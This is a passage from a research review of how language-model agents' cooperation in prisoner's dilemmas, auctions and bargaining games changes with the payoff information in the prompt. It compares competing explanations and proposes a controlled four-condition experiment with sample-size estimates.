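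Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves that threshold at 50%, and it hardly changed the behavior of the five models tested. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 lowers the threshold to 20%, and with this change Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B started cooperating at much lower scores. These three models were therefore responding to the incentives rather than the size of the numbers. Gemini 3 Flash also switched more sharply from defection to cooperation when it reasoned more, so calculation led it to cooperate once the score was high enough.

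The researchers then replaced the exact payoffs with a ranking of the outcomes. The overall pattern stayed similar, but cooperation was lower at scores where the models had been switching between actions. The models' written reasoning shows that they usually filled in the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs and calculated with those. Removing the numbers from a familiar game may therefore not stop models from calculating with payoffs.

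Differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting scaling results. Kundu and colleagues multiplied payoffs by 3 and 10, which produced ordinary whole numbers, whereas the largest shifts in Han and colleagues' study involved fractions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in both scaling tests, was the least sensitive of the five that Han and colleagues tested. Kundu and colleagues also collected only ten answers per decision, too few to detect small effects.

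### Other changes in the prompt

Adding payoffs makes a prompt longer, draws attention to the other player and suggests that the new information is important. If these side effects cause the shifts, irrelevant information should change cooperation too.

The similarity experiments give some evidence that mentioning a score can change cooperation even when the score is unavailable or random. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity, but sometimes cooperated when it said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated more at higher scores when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. These random scores mostly didn't affect DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, but the two models cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the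 score reached 100%.

Wording also mattered. When the prompt gave the scores as differences instead of similarities, so that 90% similar became 10% different, Gemma 4 31B cooperated only if the difference was zero. However, all of this evidence concerns similarity scores, and irrelevant payoffs might not have the same effect.

Prompts can also differ by accident. In the scaling study, the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told agents to maximize a reward. The study compared scales within each language, which keeps this error constant, but differences between languages could come from the wording.

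Other changes were deliberate: Kang's experiment and the simulated company both withheld more than the other agents' payoffs.

Prompt length alone probably doesn't explain the loss of cooperation in long games. Liu and colleagues kept 80 past rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content of the history mattered.

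### How the explanations fit the cases

Each explanation fits at least one of the earlier experiments and has trouble with another:

| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Auctions: with exact values, sellers asked for more in all ten models and buyers offered less in nine | Repeated prisoner's dilemma: a program that calculated ahead cooperated more with known payoffs |
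| Concern for others' payoffs | Price bargaining: several models settled on fairly even splits when they could have demanded nearly everything | Simulated company: without the Revenue Board, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 answered fewer requests but completed more tasks |
| Failure to use information | Two-resource trade: weaker models needed exact values to find deals that rankings already implied | Auctions: prices moved in each trader's own favor instead of at random |
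| Form of the numbers | Route choice: showing regret instead of payoffs put more drivers on the bridge, even when they could have calculated it | Price bargaining: exact values helped GPT-5.1 when the two limits were close and hurt it when they were far apart |
| Other prompt changes | Simulated company: hiding the board also removed agents' earlier thoughts | Auctions with one informed side: gains moved toward whichever side had the exact values |

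More than one mechanism probably causes the shifts. In two-resource trade, for example, exact values could help agents both find better deals and demand more.

### An experiment that could separate them

A cleaner test would keep the instructions fixed and change only the numbers. Two players would choose once between two neutrally named actions, in one of four conditions:

| Condition | Agent's own payoffs | Other numbers |
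|---|---|---|
| Own only | Shown | None |
| Others' only | Hidden | The other player's payoffs |
| Both | Shown | The other player's payoffs |
| Irrelevant numbers | Shown | Payoffs from an unrelated game, in the same format |

A version with no numbers would provide a baseline. Models fill in missing payoffs when they recognize a game, so the payoff tables should be unfamiliar, and the two players' payoffs should differ enough that an agent can't infer one from the other.

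Researchers could test the calculation explanation by comparing the baseline with the own-only condition, with reasoning both on and off. If calculation displaces a cooperative habit, showing an agent only its own payoffs should reduce cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Adding the other player's payoffs should make little further difference.

A test for concern about others must remove any need to predict their choices, which the prompt could do by stating that the other player has already cooperated. A self-interested agent that knows its own payoffs would then have no use for the other player's. Researchers could keep the agent's payoffs at 5, 3, 1 and 0 while raising the other player's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 8 and its temptation payoff to 10, which preserves the dilemma. The *w* needed to cooperate would fall from 2/3 to 1/4, so an agent with a *w* of 1/2 would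 switch from defecting to cooperating. The others'-only condition would help identify envy. Cooperating always raises the other player's payoff in this game, so an altruist would cooperate, an envious agent would defect, and a self-interested agent would have no basis for choosing.

Changing one payoff in the Up-and-Down game could reveal whether an agent fails to use the column player's payoffs. If the row player earned 6 instead of 2 for Up against Left, a player that thought Left and Right equally likely would choose Up, because Up would average 3 and Down 2. A player that saw the column player's payoffs could predict Right and should choose Down. If an agent that saw them still chose Up, researchers could add a sentence saying that Right always earns the column player more. An agent that then switched to Down probably had trouble interpreting the payoffs, while one that still chose Up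 was probably failing to act on the prediction.

Researchers could test whether the form of the numbers matters by writing the same amount as $0.50 or 50 cents. Unlike rescaling alone, this would change the notation without changing the value. The irrelevant-numbers condition would measure the remaining effects of a longer prompt with more figures. If irrelevant payoffs changed cooperation as much as the other player's real payoffs did, the change would provide little evidence about how agents use payoff information.

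Such a test would need far more than ten answers per decision. If a model cooperates half the time, the standard error of its cooperation rate with ten answers is 16 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions with 80% probability takes about 400 answers per condition, preferably spread over many payoff tables so that the result doesn't depend on one set of numbers.
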